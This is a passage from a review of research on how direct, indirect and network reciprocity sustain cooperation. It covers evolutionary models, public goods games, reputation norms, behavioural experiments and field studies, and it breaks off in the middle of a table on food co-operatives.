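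| | Copy the best neighbour | Copy a better neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Large population with tit-for-tat | cooperation levels off | full cooperation above 300 agents |
| Large population without tit-for-tat | universal defection | cooperation can survive |
| Denser network | helps only up to a point | more cooperation |

The most successful agent in a neighbourhood is often a defector that has exploited many partners at once. If agents copy the best performer, this defector's strategy spreads quickly, especially in dense networks, where defectors have more partners to exploit. If agents copy anyone who does better than they do, moderately successful reciprocators can also spread, which gives cooperation more time to become established.

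Some forgiveness helped under both rules. When reciprocators who relied on third parties saw that a partner had defected, they could check how that partner had treated somebody else before deciding whether to cooperate. This second check raised cooperation, particularly in populations without tit-for-tat, but too much forgiveness let defectors go unpunished. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, agents who accept either record benefit similarly because they also look for a second piece of evidence before refusing to cooperate.

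### Dividing the work or competing

The two models seem to disagree about whether memory and reputation belong together, but they answer different questions:

| | Kawakatsu and colleagues | Righi and Takács |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses each mechanism | the same agent, with different partners | different agents |
| Third-party information | one public reputation, sometimes wrong | particular past actions, always accurate |
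| Contacts | a few neighbours and many strangers | neighbours only |
| Test | can one mutant take over a neighbourhood? | which of several types takes over? |

Tit-for-tat wins in the second model, but reputation could still be useful to agents who remember their partners. Every type relies on a single source of information, so the simulations can show which source works better alone but not whether an agent would benefit from using both. A tit-for-tat player that has forgotten Bob's last move defects, although it could ask a common neighbour instead. An agent that did so might well beat both tit-for-tat and connected reciprocity, but Righi and Takács did not include one.

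The comparison after memory loss also favours reputation, because only tit-for-tat players forget, while the others always learn exactly what a partner did to a third agent. In practice, someone who can't keep track of 24 partners would probably find it even harder to keep track of how those partners treat each other. Gossip could make up for this, but only if it is honest.

The first model assumes that neighbours remember each other and strangers do not, so agents don't have to choose between memory and reputation. This is realistic, but it means the model assumes the division between the two instead of letting it evolve. The model also depends on public reputations. If strangers disagreed about Alice, her good deeds elsewhere would repair her relationship with Bob less reliably.

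The two models are closer when neighbourhoods have more than two members, because an agent in the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues then copies a neighbour's last action towards anyone in the neighbourhood, including a third member. This is nearly the same as connected reciprocity. The authors suspect that resisting both kinds of mutant would be harder if agents responded only to how a neighbour had treated them personally. If so, what the authors call direct reciprocity works partly because it includes information from closed triads.

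In both models, ties are fixed, so agents cannot leave a neighbour who exploits them. The share of games with neighbours is also fixed, so agents cannot respond to bad treatment by playing strangers more often. People in real communities can often do both. Removing a defector from a triad might protect the others better than retaliation does, but it would also leave them with fewer common neighbours to learn from.

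Neither study isolates the effect of local imitation. Righi and Takács remove tit-for-tat players from some simulations, and Kawakatsu and colleagues vary the mix of games, but both always keep imitation local. Network structure can make repeated dealings more effective, but measuring its contribution in these models would require running the same strategies with imitation across the whole population. The payoffs in Righi and Takács's model suggest that defectors would then threaten forgiving agents less, while unconditional cooperators would threaten them more.

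## Do the combinations still work when the task is a group effort?

In the donation game, an agent that refuses to help a defector harms only the defector. In a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing harms the whole group, because all members share the multiplied contributions. Suppose that ten agents can each contribute 1 unit to a pot that is doubled and shared equally, and that one of them free-rides. If a contributor stops in protest, the free rider loses 0.2, but so does each of the eight remaining contributors, so eight ninths of the harm falls on agents who did nothing wrong. Those agents may then stop contributing as well.

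### Why reciprocity weakens as groups grow

Boyd and Richerson analysed this problem in 1988. Their reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue only if enough of the other members contributed in the previous round. If reciprocators tolerate one free rider, nothing deters an agent from becoming that free rider. In the group of ten, it earns 1.8 per round while the contributors earn 0.8. If they tolerate none, free riding is no longer worthwhile, but reciprocators can keep cooperating only in groups made up entirely of reciprocators, which become less likely as group size increases.

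A simple calculation shows how quickly the problem grows. Suppose that reciprocators tolerate no free riders, that the pot always doubles, and that a share p of the population are reciprocators. Groups of n agents form at random and play another round with probability δ. In the first round, a reciprocator earns 1 − 2/n less than it would by free riding. If all the others are reciprocators too, it then earns 1 in every later round, and there are δ/(1 − δ) of these on average. In any other group, contributions stop after the first round. Reciprocators therefore do better than free riders if

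p^(n − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − 2/n.

The table shows the smallest such share for δ = 0.9. A single failure ends cooperation in a group of reciprocators, so the last column shows how long cooperation lasts if one contribution in a hundred fails by accident.

| Group size | Share of reciprocators needed | Average rounds until the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 25.4 |
| 10 | 76% | 10.5 |
| 20 | 89% | 5.5 |
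| 50 | 96% | 2.5 |

If no one makes mistakes, a population of reciprocators can keep free riders out at any group size, as long as δ is at least 1/2. So large groups mainly make it harder for cooperation to start and to survive mistakes.

Assortment helps reciprocators much less in larger groups than in pairs. Suppose reciprocators are rare, but each other member of a reciprocator's group has a 25 per cent chance of sharing its strategy. Reciprocators then need more than 32 later rounds on average to do better than free riders in a group of four, and more than 200,000 in a group of ten.

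### One bad reputation stops the group

If groups keep changing, reputation can help agents target free riders more selectively when they withhold contributions. A known free rider takes its bad reputation into every group it joins, while a contributor suffers only when grouped with a free rider. If 1 per cent of agents free-ride and groups have three members, contributors share a group with a free rider only about 2 per cent of the time. Agents can therefore withhold contributions whenever a free rider is present without harming contributors much.

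Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, looked for social norms that make use of this. In their model, three random members of a large population play one round together, and an observer then gives each member a public reputation. This new reputation can depend on the member's action, their previous reputation and how many of the other two have good reputations, which makes twelve situations. Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of a norm and a strategy to find those that sustain some cooperation and resist every rare mutant.

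When the pot doubled and each type of error had a rate of 2 per cent, 656 combinations passed. The best 128 earned more than 91 per cent of what full cooperation would bring, and all of them followed the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". An agent that contributes when both of the others are good earns a good reputation, and one that refuses earns a bad one. If exactly one of the others is bad, a good agent withholds its contribution and stays good.

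This rule fixes five of the twelve verdicts. Each of the other seven can take either value, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms. Those seven include the verdicts on agents who face two bad partners, which seldom happens when almost everyone cooperates. The norms must stop the first free rider from profiting, rather than handle these rare cases.

The 128 combinations stood out even more when contributions were less productive:

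| Multiplier | Stable cooperative combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 656 |
| 1.5 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 24 |

At a multiplier of 1.1, only the combinations that follow the rule remain. The rule also produced the most cooperation in groups of four, where 2,048 combinations followed it.

But halting for one bad member loses more cooperation in larger groups. With error rates of 2 per cent, about 4 per cent of agents have a bad reputation at any time, half because a contribution failed and half because an observer misjudged them. An agent with two partners therefore halts about 8 per cent of the time. If the share of bad reputations stayed the same in groups of ten, at least one of the nine others would have a bad reputation in 31 per cent of rounds.

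Some of the norms can also trap a population in defection. With 12 of the 128 combinations, agents with bad reputations struggle to recover when there are few good agents. A population that starts with enough good reputations becomes cooperative, while one that starts with too few ends up with almost everyone considered bad. The comparable models for pairs always settle at the same level, wherever they start. Wei and colleagues found that the trap appears only when observers wrongly give bad reputations much more often than they wrongly give good ones. In the case they examined most closely, wrongly given bad reputations could be 20 times as common as wrongly given good ones without creating the trap.

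### How much should a group tolerate?

An earlier model allows more tolerance. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent considers the rest of its group good if a large enough share of them have good reputations. This collective reputation replaces the recipient's reputation in the leading eight norms. Groups of ten formed at random in a population of 60. Opinions were private, and outsiders saw 90 per cent of the games and misread 5 per cent of the actions they saw.

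Without reputation, unconditional contributors do better than free riders in this population only if each unit contributed returns more than 1.18 units to each group member. The threshold is above 1 because a contributor also benefits the agents it competes with. All eight norms could sustain some cooperation below this threshold if agents judged groups by a moderate standard. Four of them, including consistent standing and staying, still did so when a contributor got back less than half of what it gave.

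Free riders went unpunished if the standard was too low, and contributors lost their good reputations for refusals that should have been excused if it was too high. A high standard could also improve the reputation of free riders. When agents required 90 per cent of a group to be good, followers of simple standing and stern judging considered more than 70 per cent of unconditional defectors good. This happened because almost every group counted as bad, and under these norms a bad agent becomes good again by refusing to help a bad group.

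These results are compatible with the rule that one bad member should stop the group, because that rule comes from a model with small groups and public reputations. If an agent privately considers 90 per cent of cooperators good, it will approve of both partners in a group of three 81 per cent of the time, but of all nine partners in a group of ten only 39 per cent of the time. Groups therefore need more tolerance when they are larger and their members disagree about reputations.

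Agents may not adopt the standard that is best for everyone. Wei and colleagues let followers of each norm choose whether 10, 40 or 70 per cent of a group had to be good. Under four norms, including consistent standing and stern judging, the strictest standard took over when contributions brought little return. Strict agents often contributed nothing while benefiting from the contributions of more tolerant agents. All four norms disapprove of good agents who help bad groups, so tolerance also damaged an agent's reputation.

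### Passing help on to a whole group

Agents can also direct help within a group if they do not have to share it equally. In *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence*, Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2026) extended their pairwise model of integrated reciprocators to groups of N agents. A contributor pays c to create a benefit b that goes entirely to the other members, as when someone brings food for colleagues.

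An integrated reciprocator that received help in the previous round passes it on by contributing to everyone in the group. Otherwise, it divides its gift among the members with good reputations, or gives nothing if there are none. Selective gifts avoid the punishment problem because they exclude free riders without depriving contributors.

If b is greater than 2c, reciprocators and defectors coexist. Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, give the share of reciprocators as

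1 − (c/(b − c))^(1/(N − 1)).

The table uses this formula and the model's assumptions about when reciprocators give, with c = 1:

| Group size | Reciprocators, b = 3 | Agents who contribute in a round, b = 3 | Reciprocators, b = 5 | Agents who contribute in a round, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 75% | 70% |
| 3 | 29% | 22% | 50% | 47% |
| 5 | 16% | 12% | 29% | 27% |
| 10 | 7% | 6% | 14% | 13% |

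To see why neither type displaces the other, let w be the probability that a reciprocator finds no other reciprocators in its group. It then receives no help, so w is also the probability that it gives selectively in the next round. Its average advantage over a defector is

(1 − w)(w(b − c) − c).

When reciprocators are rare, w is close to 1. They have rarely just received help, so when two of them meet, they usually reward each other and exclude defectors. When reciprocators are common, w is close to 0. Almost all of them have just received help and pass it on to everyone, including defectors, who then earn more because they give nothing. The two types earn the same when w equals c/(b − c).

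In a larger group, each reciprocator is more likely to have just received help, even when reciprocators make up the same share of the group. They therefore start giving indiscriminately while they are still a small minority.

Following two kinds of information may also have a cost. In the model, even a small cost prevents a few reciprocators from invading a population of defectors, and a large one eliminates the mixture. For b = 3 and c = 1, the payoff equations give a limit of 0.125 per round for any group size. A smaller cost makes an established mixture more stable. Other conditional strategies would also incur the cost, but defectors do not because they ignore all information.

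However, the way agents judge each other already favours this result. They consider an agent good only if it passes on help after receiving it and otherwise helps only good members. Unconditional cooperators fail this test because they help defectors, and agents who practise just one of the two kinds of reciprocity also fail it. The agents with good reputations are therefore almost exactly those who use the integrated strategy. The model also assumes that reputations are public and free of errors, which is harder to achieve in a group because an observer has to know what every member received in the previous round.

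### Paying contributors a larger share

Groups can also change how they divide the proceeds. *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined this with a network and a form of reputation. The model had 2,500 agents on a square grid, and each played in its own group and its four neighbours' groups. Part of each pot was shared equally, and the rest depended on scores that agents received from their neighbours. Cooperators received positive scores, which were higher when more of their neighbours cooperated, and defectors received negative ones.

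Suppose that four members of a group of five contribute 1 each, that the pot triples to 12, and that the contributors all have the same score. If everyone gets an equal share, contributors end up with 1.4 and the defector with 2.4. If 40 per cent of the pot depends on appraisal, the defector gets none of that part, so contributors end up with 1.64 and the defector with 1.44. Contributors here end up with more than the defector once over a third of the pot depends on appraisal.

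Scores also add up to a reputation, which makes successful agents more likely to be imitated. Li and colleagues varied the two parts separately and measured the smallest multiplier at which cooperation survived:

| Share of the pot paid by appraisal | Reputation affects imitation | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 3.4 |
| 50% | no | 2.7 |
| 40% | yes | 2.0 |

Without any of these mechanisms, contributing in a group of five would benefit the contributor only if contributions were multiplied by more than 5. Appraisal lowers the required multiplier from 3.4 to 2.0 when reputation is present. Reputation lowers it from 2.7 to 2.0 or less when the group divides half of the pot by appraisal. But reputation helps little when the group shares almost everything equally, because contributors then have no payoff advantage for reputation to amplify.

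The grid matters most when appraisal is weak. At a multiplier of 3, with a tenth of the pot paid by appraisal, cooperators recovered on the grid but died out when Li and colleagues redirected a tenth of the links to distant agents. With 30 per cent or more paid by appraisal, cooperators took over both the grid and the rewired network. On the grid, they formed clusters. Cooperators in the interior received higher scores and larger payments than those at the border, which helped the clusters expand.

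The model includes reputation but hardly involves indirect reciprocity, since no agent looks at anyone's record when deciding whether to contribute. Appraisal works by giving contributors back more of what they create. The scores in this model are always accurate, but appraisal solves the punishment problem only if the group can measure contributions and enforce unequal shares.

### When local cooperation undermines larger groups

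Another way to punish free riders is to refuse them help in a separate activity. In Panchanathan and Boyd's 2004 model, agents first play a public goods game and then can help individual members of their group. Agents who help only contributors can punish a free rider without reducing anyone else's share of the public good. By refusing, the punisher also keeps the payoff it would have given up to help, so agents have no reason to leave the punishment to others.

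Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, argue that this solution can fail when people belong to groups of different sizes. In their model, several local groups make up one global group. Each agent can contribute to a local pool, a global pool, or neither, and then decides whether to help a random member of its local group. Agents can reserve this help for local contributors, for global contributors, or for anyone who contributes to either pool and also helps others.

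One example has five local groups. A contribution costs 1 and produces 3 in the global pool or 2 in a local pool, so each agent nets 2 if everyone contributes globally and 1 if everyone contributes locally. But the benefits of global contributions are spread over all five groups. If a whole group switches to its own pool, each member loses 0.6 from the global pool and gains 2 from the local one, while still sharing in what the other groups contribute globally. The other groups have the same incentive to switch, and if they all do, everyone nets 1 instead of 2.

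To prevent a local group from switching, a contribution to the global pool would have to produce more than the number of groups times what a local contribution produces. In the example, it would have to produce more than 10 instead of 3. Global cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as a population divides into more groups.

Reputation still protects global cooperation against small numbers of local cooperators, because the rest of their group refuse to help them. In the example, giving and receiving help brings each agent a net benefit of about 1.9 per round. According to the model's equations, agents gain by switching to local cooperation only if more than about 58 per cent of their local group switch together. Once a majority have switched, they can reward each other for local contributions, and reputation then supports cooperation within the smaller group. Schnell and Muthukrishna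 compare this to corruption, where people remain loyal to family and friends at the expense of society.

In *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation* (2024), Gross, Méder and colleagues object that this result depends on agents exchanging individual help only within their local group. Schnell and Muthukrishna answer in *Reply to Gross et al.* (2024) that they made this assumption deliberately, because people interact most with their local group and tend to favour its members. But they agree that global cooperation would be more stable if people dealt with outsiders more often than with their own group.

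Suppose that, in the example, global contributors in the other groups refuse to help any agent who contributes only locally. A group that switches to local contributions gains 1.4 per member from the pools but loses the part of the 1.9 that comes from meetings with outsiders. Switching leaves its members worse off if outsiders account for more than about 74 per cent of these meetings. If agents in five equally large groups met at random, outsiders would account for about 80 per cent, just enough to protect global cooperation. So the objection is correct, but the groups would have to be almost completely mixed. Reputations would also have to spread between them, or outsiders would not know whom to refuse.

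### Competition between groups

Schnell and Muthukrishna's local groups do not compete directly. In a 2024 modelling study, groups did compete, and their members also dealt with each other repeatedly. The two mechanisms worked together in cases where each failed by itself. However, the agents played in pairs, so they did not face the problem of punishing one member of a group without harming the rest.

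The populations consisted of 40 groups of 24 agents. One agent could transfer any part of its endowment to another, who received double the amount and could then transfer something back. In the repeated games, the same two agents did this 100 times. A strategy specified an agent's first transfer and its response to its partner's latest transfer.

Repeated interactions alone sustained cooperation only when the study restricted how agents could respond to each other. With more freedom, agents could use what the study calls ambiguous reciprocity, giving more than an ungenerous partner but less than a generous one. For example, an agent might give 30 per cent of its endowment to a partner who gave nothing and 70 per cent to a partner who gave everything. Two such agents would each end up giving 50 per cent.

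These strategies could spread because cooperators who always gave the maximum never had to respond to anyone giving less. Their responses to smaller amounts therefore drifted, as tit-for-tat players can drift towards unconditional cooperation, until ambiguous strategies could exploit them. Strategies that gave less than they received then displaced the ambiguous ones, and cooperation collapsed. Extending the games to 1,000 rounds made almost no difference.

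When all games were one-shot, competition between groups also failed to sustain cooperation under most conditions. It worked only if few agents moved between groups, the group with more resources was very likely to win, and agents moved before they played. If they moved after playing but before the groups competed, they took their gains with them, and a cooperative group lost much of its advantage.

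With both mechanisms, cooperation within groups evolved under a much wider range of conditions, including some with high migration. The study's term for this is "super-additive" cooperation, because the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. Repeated interactions made cooperative groups possible, and competition favoured them before drift could destroy them. This happened even though differences between groups accounted for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies.

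Nowak's 2026 simulations show that direct reciprocity can succeed without competition between groups, at least in large populations with frequent mutation. Part of the difference from the 2024 result may be that his agents could only cooperate or defect, so they could not use strategies that reduce a partner's generosity by small amounts. The 2024 result therefore supports combining the mechanisms when agents can choose how much to give, but it does not prove that direct reciprocity always needs group competition.

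This combination also doesn't help cooperation spread beyond the group. In the simulations, agents matched or exceeded the generosity of their own group's members, but they gave outsiders little and returned less than outsiders gave them. People from two groups in Papua New Guinea behaved much the same way in an accompanying experiment. Competition between groups can therefore protect reciprocity within them while strengthening the local loyalties that, in Schnell and Muthukrishna's model, undermine cooperation on a larger scale.

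## Do people combine the three, and does it help them?

People rarely deal with one kind of reciprocity at a time. A colleague who asks for a favour may have done one before, may be known in the office as helpful or selfish, and may tell others how the request went. Experiments can add or remove these considerations, but only in artificial situations, while field studies of real relationships struggle to separate the different kinds of reciprocity.

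### Four forms of reciprocity, alone and together

Melamed, Simpson and Abernathy (2020), in *The robustness of reciprocity*, tested whether each form of reciprocity still influences people when the others are present. In each decision, a participant had ten points and could give any number of them to a recipient, who received double. The experiment divided indirect reciprocity into two parts, giving more because an onlooker may reward it and giving more to those who have given to others. Together with direct and generalized reciprocity, that made four forms with three levels each:

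| Form | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | absent | recipient has already given to the participant | recipient can give something back later |
| Generalized reciprocity | absent | one other person has given to the participant | two others have |
| Reputational giving | absent | one onlooker can reward the participant | two onlookers can |
| Rewarding reputation | absent | recipient has given to one third party | recipient has given to two |

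This design has 3⁴ = 81 conditions. The 709 participants, recruited through the online platform Mechanical Turk, each faced six randomly chosen conditions and made 4,254 decisions in total.

All four forms increased giving. Participants gave 0.51 points more when the recipient could return the favour, 0.41 more when one onlooker could reward them and 0.52 more when two could. They passed on 0.13 points for every point others had given them, and gave a recipient 0.18 points more for every point the recipient had given to third parties. Someone who had given away all ten points therefore received about 1.8 points more than someone who had given nothing.

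Participants gave more than they did without any information if the recipient had earlier given them five points or more, and less if the recipient had given them four or fewer. In most models an agent either helps or refuses, and these participants seem to have treated a small gift as a refusal.

Each form of reciprocity kept its effect when the others were present, with one exception. If the recipient had already given to the participant, how much the recipient had given to others no longer mattered. Onlookers had less influence when direct reciprocity was possible, and participants passed on less of what they had received when they knew how the recipient had treated third parties, but neither effect disappeared.

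The effects of the forms of reciprocity mostly add up, but they do not amplify each other. When a recipient could reciprocate and an onlooker could also reward the participant, giving rose by roughly 0.9 points out of ten, a modest improvement on either form alone.

Melamed and colleagues could separate the forms this cleanly because a computer simulated the other people and drew their gifts at random. Nothing a participant did could change how others behaved, so the experiment shows how people respond to each form, but not whether a group of people who respond this way would keep cooperating. Participants also saw all the relevant information on one screen just before deciding. In everyday life they would have to notice or remember it, which is probably harder for a stranger's record than for a favour received in person.

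### When experience and reputation conflict

Participants let their own experience override a recipient's reputation in an earlier experiment too, this time with real partners. In *Personal experience and reputation interact in human decisions to help reciprocally*, Molleman, van den Broek and Egas (2013) had 180 students play at least 100 rounds in groups of 12. Each round, a computer paired the students at random and made one member of each pair the donor. Helping cost the donor 150 points and gave the recipient 250. Donors could pay five points to see how the recipient had recently treated them, and five to see how the recipient had recently treated others.

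Donors bought at least some information before about half of their decisions. When they bought both kinds, a good record of either kind made them more likely to help. The two records sometimes pointed in opposite directions:

| Experience | Reputation | Helped | Refused | Share who helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 41 | 18 | 69% |
| Bad | Good | 24 | 29 | 45% |

Donors who trusted only their own experience would have refused everyone in the second row, while donors who accepted a good record of either kind would have refused no one. The students' behavior fell between the two. Molleman and colleagues conclude that cooperation prevails when either record is good, which resembles the tolerant strategy that does well in models with errors. Their conclusion fits the first row better than the second, where most donors refused. The experiment also had only 112 such conflicts, too few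 to show how many individuals followed each rule.

The preference for personal experience is striking because the students had so little of it. With 11 possible partners, two students met about nine times in 100 rounds, and each was the donor in only about half of those meetings. A donor who looked up a recipient near the end would typically have found four or five decisions the recipient had made toward them, compared with six toward others. In one group of sessions, students could see at most two decisions from personal experience but up to 20 toward others, and they still often paid to see the two.

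Donors did respond to the quality of the information, much as the agents do in the model of Schmid and colleagues. When one in six pieces of reputational information was false, donors shifted their requests towards information from their own experience. When reputational records were longer, they asked for them more often. Neither change affected how often they helped. But every session offered both kinds of information, so the experiment doesn't show whether having both produced more cooperation than having only one. Earlier experiments that tested the two separately gave conflicting results about which led to more helping.

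The students could not see why a recipient had refused somebody, so they could not apply a norm that excuses justified refusals. *Reputation-based cooperation* describes an experiment in which donors could ask for such information. Many did, especially to find out why a recipient had refused to help. Donors tended to help recipients who had refused selfish people and to refuse those who had turned away helpful ones, as norms such as simple standing and stern judging require. However, many participants looked only at whether the recipient had helped. Real populations seem to contain several norms, while most models of reputation assume that everybody judges by the same one.

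### Networks without imitation

Donors in these experiments could treat each partner differently. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012), each player instead chose one action per round for all neighbours. The experiment placed 625 people on a square grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network with 2 to 16 each. In each pairing of neighbours, two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone who faced a defector earned nothing.

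The two networks gave almost identical results, although many models had predicted that uneven networks would be particularly good for cooperation. Cooperation started at about 60 per cent, soon dropped to 40 per cent and then declined slowly to about 30 per cent. In a second phase, the same people received new neighbours every round, and cooperation was low from the beginning.

The payoffs alone do not explain why the grid failed. Because the gain from defecting is 3 against a cooperator and zero against a defector, the game has no single benefit-to-cost ratio to compare with the number of neighbours. But the correction that Ohtsuki and Nowak derived for death-birth updating applies to any two-player game. With four neighbours, it is

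H = (5 × 7 − 10)/(5 × 2) = 2.5.

A cooperator's payoff against a defector then rises from 0 to 2.5, and the defector's falls from 10 to 7.5. Under weak selection the two types should coexist, with cooperators making up about 83 per cent of the population.

That prediction assumes that people copy successful neighbours, and the participants did not. They could see their neighbours' payoffs, but differences in payoff did not predict their next choices. Many behaved as "moody" conditional cooperators. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had done so. After defecting, they hardly responded to their neighbours' cooperation, and if anything took advantage of it. Others cooperated or defected almost regardless of what their neighbours did.

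Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, had already used such behaviour, seen in an earlier experiment, to predict that the type of network would make no difference. A simplified case shows why. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, and each person's chance of cooperating rises linearly with the share of neighbours who cooperate, then the average chance of cooperating depends only on how many people cooperated in the last round, wherever they are in the network, and the clusters of cooperators that form do not spread.

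The comparison between fixed and changing neighbours is less conclusive than the one between networks. The phase with changing neighbours always came second, after 51 rounds in which people had learned to expect little cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found that a sizeable group cooperated less in the second phase, and suggest that retaliation no longer worked there. Fixed neighbours may therefore have supported some direct reciprocity, although a player could not retaliate against one neighbour without punishing all of them.

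A later experiment did find that fixed networks help sustain cooperation. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues varied the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) and the number of neighbours (k). Cooperation remained high when b/c was greater than k, but declined when b/c was lower or when players received new neighbours each round.

This is the threshold that Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues had derived for death-birth updating, but the match does not prove that people cooperated for the reason given in the theory. Suppose that each player's chance of cooperating equals the share of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. A player who cooperates pays c for each neighbour, or ck in total. Each neighbour then sees one more cooperator among its k neighbours, so its chance of cooperating in the next round rises by 1/k. Across all k neighbours,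 this adds one act of cooperation on average, worth b to the player. A player who looks one round ahead therefore gains by cooperating if b is greater than ck.

The condition is the same, even though nobody has imitated a successful neighbour. Changing the neighbours every round would also remove this incentive, because the people who saw the player cooperate would no longer be its partners. Comparing fixed with changing neighbours therefore cannot separate the effects of network and direct reciprocity. The benefit of fixed neighbours may come from repeated dealings rather than clusters, as *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* argues.

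### Reputation in four Colombian communities

In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) studied four rural communities in Colombia, where people already knew each other. They showed 496 residents photographs of the other adults in their community and asked them to mark those who were especially generous or selfish. The residents also played three games with real money. In one, they could keep coins or place them on other people's photographs. In another, they could take coins from the photographs. In the third, they could pay 1,000 pesos to reduce somebody's earnings by 4,000. The study collected 53,876 ratings and transfers.

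Residents did not find out who had given to them, taken from them or punished them, so any reciprocity in the games had to come from their existing relationships. Giving was clearly reciprocal. On the coast, residents gave to about 5 per cent of the people they could have given to, but to 21 per cent of those who had given to them. Taking was so common that the same comparison shows little difference. They took from 59 per cent of the people they could have taken from and 63 per cent of those who had taken from them.

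To separate personal relationships from reputation, Redhead and colleagues divided the likelihood of each transfer into three parts. Alice may give to Bob because she gives to many people, because many people give to Bob, or because of something particular to the two of them. Correlations between the particular parts measure direct reciprocity. Correlations between what a person receives from the whole community and how the community rates that person measure indirect reciprocity. The main estimates were:

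| | Coast | Lowland | Highland | Altiplano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Within pairs** | | | | |
| Alice gives to Bob, Bob gives to Alice | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Alice considers Bob generous, Alice gives to Bob | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Alice considers Bob selfish, Alice punishes Bob | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.16* | 0.82 |
| **Across the community** | | | | |
| Many consider Bob generous, many give to Bob | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
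| Many consider Bob selfish, many punish Bob | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.12* | 0.57 |
| Many consider Bob selfish, many take from Bob | −0.09* | 0.04* | 0.36 | −0.16* |

An asterisk means that the 89 per cent credible interval includes zero. The highland community had only 45 participants, who rarely punished anybody.

Most of these results agree with the models. People favoured those who favoured them, and also those with a good reputation in the community. One recent model, though, proposed that the threat of exploitation keeps people cooperative, and it predicts that people take mainly from those known to be selfish. Residents did take more coins from people they personally considered selfish, but outside the highlands a community reputation for selfishness did not reliably affect how much they took. Such a reputation led to punishment much more consistently.

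Reputations also varied with the observer. In the coastal and altiplano communities, people whom many considered generous were also considered selfish by many. Redhead and colleagues interpret this as a lack of consensus, which supports models with private reputations over those with public ones.

The correlations across the community do not prove that anyone acted on reputation. Suppose Bob helps each of his 150 neighbours equally, so each has personal reasons to consider him generous and give him coins. Since these relationships all look alike, the model attributes the whole pattern to Bob's standing in the community. Many separate cases of direct reciprocity would then look like indirect reciprocity. Ruling this out would require knowing how people treat somebody they have heard about but never dealt with.

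Other factors, such as kinship or friendship, could also explain the correlations within pairs, and the study did not control for relatedness or wealth. Need probably matters too. People whom many rated as selfish were slightly more likely to receive coins, and Redhead and colleagues suggest that these were often the poorest residents, who could not afford to be generous but whom others wanted to help.

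Inconsistent names for the mechanisms add to the difficulty. Redhead and colleagues use "generalized reciprocity" for a correlation between how much people give overall and how much they receive, not for passing help on. *What is reciprocity?* lists 34 terms for reciprocity from different disciplines, some with overlapping definitions, and reports a survey of 85 experts on which terms count as reciprocity. Two studies that report the same mechanism may therefore have measured different things.

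### Strangers online

Online data can cover far more encounters, including those between strangers. *Network Exchange Patterns in Online Communities* analysed 38,483 interactions in five communities over 27 months and found patterns of direct and indirect reciprocity in who communicated with whom. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the effects of network, direct and indirect reciprocity in online societies*, also examined how these mechanisms depend on social ties.

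Direct and indirect reciprocity both increased cooperation more among people with more social connections. Without social connections, upstream reciprocity (passing on help) had a much smaller effect, and downstream reciprocity (rewarding a good reputation) had none.

In these online societies, reputation seems to have worked only among people who already had connections. This fits models in which information travels through the network, since a good deed can be rewarded only if somebody hears about it. It fits less well with the textbook view of indirect reciprocity as the mechanism for strangers who will never meet again. The model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, in which agents use reputation mainly with strangers, assumes a public record that the strangers in these societies may not have had.

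*Testing the factors driving human cooperation based on the big data*, a talk abstract from SUSTech, a Chinese university, describes a similar approach. The researchers derived measures of each mechanism from social ties, measured cooperation from joint activities, and used econometric models to look for causal effects. Reverse causation is still a serious problem, because cooperative people may acquire more connections, and people may connect with those who already cooperate with them. Having more connections also differs from network reciprocity in the models, where cooperators benefit from clustering and local imitation. The "network reciprocity" that Jiang and colleagues describe may mostly be better information and more frequent contact.

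Even perfect records of who helped whom may not show which mechanism was at work. Suppose Alice helps Bob, Bob then helps Cleo, and Cleo then helps Alice. Cleo may be passing on the help she got from Bob, or rewarding Alice for helping him. If the order is unknown, more explanations are possible. Melamed and colleagues give this ambiguity as one reason for running an experiment, where they could control what each participant knew.

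### Sharing bulk orders

Food-buying clubs offer a rare chance to observe cooperation that affects ordinary household spending. Members order in bulk from wholesalers, and an order for an item succeeds only if their shares add up to a full case. If the shares fall slightly short, someone has to take more than planned. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* (2025) analysed purchases by 1,528 people in 35 clubs over a combined 107 years of operation.

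Purchase records do not show who helped whom, so the study assumed that the member who buys the smaller share of an item is helping the one who buys the larger share, who presumably wants it more. If Alice buys the smaller share of a case of beans and Bob buys the smaller share of a sack of flour, they count as reciprocating. The study counted direct reciprocity first, then searched the remaining links for indirect reciprocity, in which help returns through other members.

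Members directly reciprocated 60 per cent of all assistance within the same order and left 17 per cent unreciprocated. The rest was direct reciprocity across orders and indirect reciprocity, which was less common and varied more over time. The models predict this predominance of direct reciprocity for small groups whose members deal with each other for years.

But much of it could arise without any intention to reciprocate. Suppose that two members share several items and that chance alone decides who takes the larger share of each. The expected proportion of assistance that would count as directly reciprocated is:

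| Items the two members share | Reciprocated by chance |
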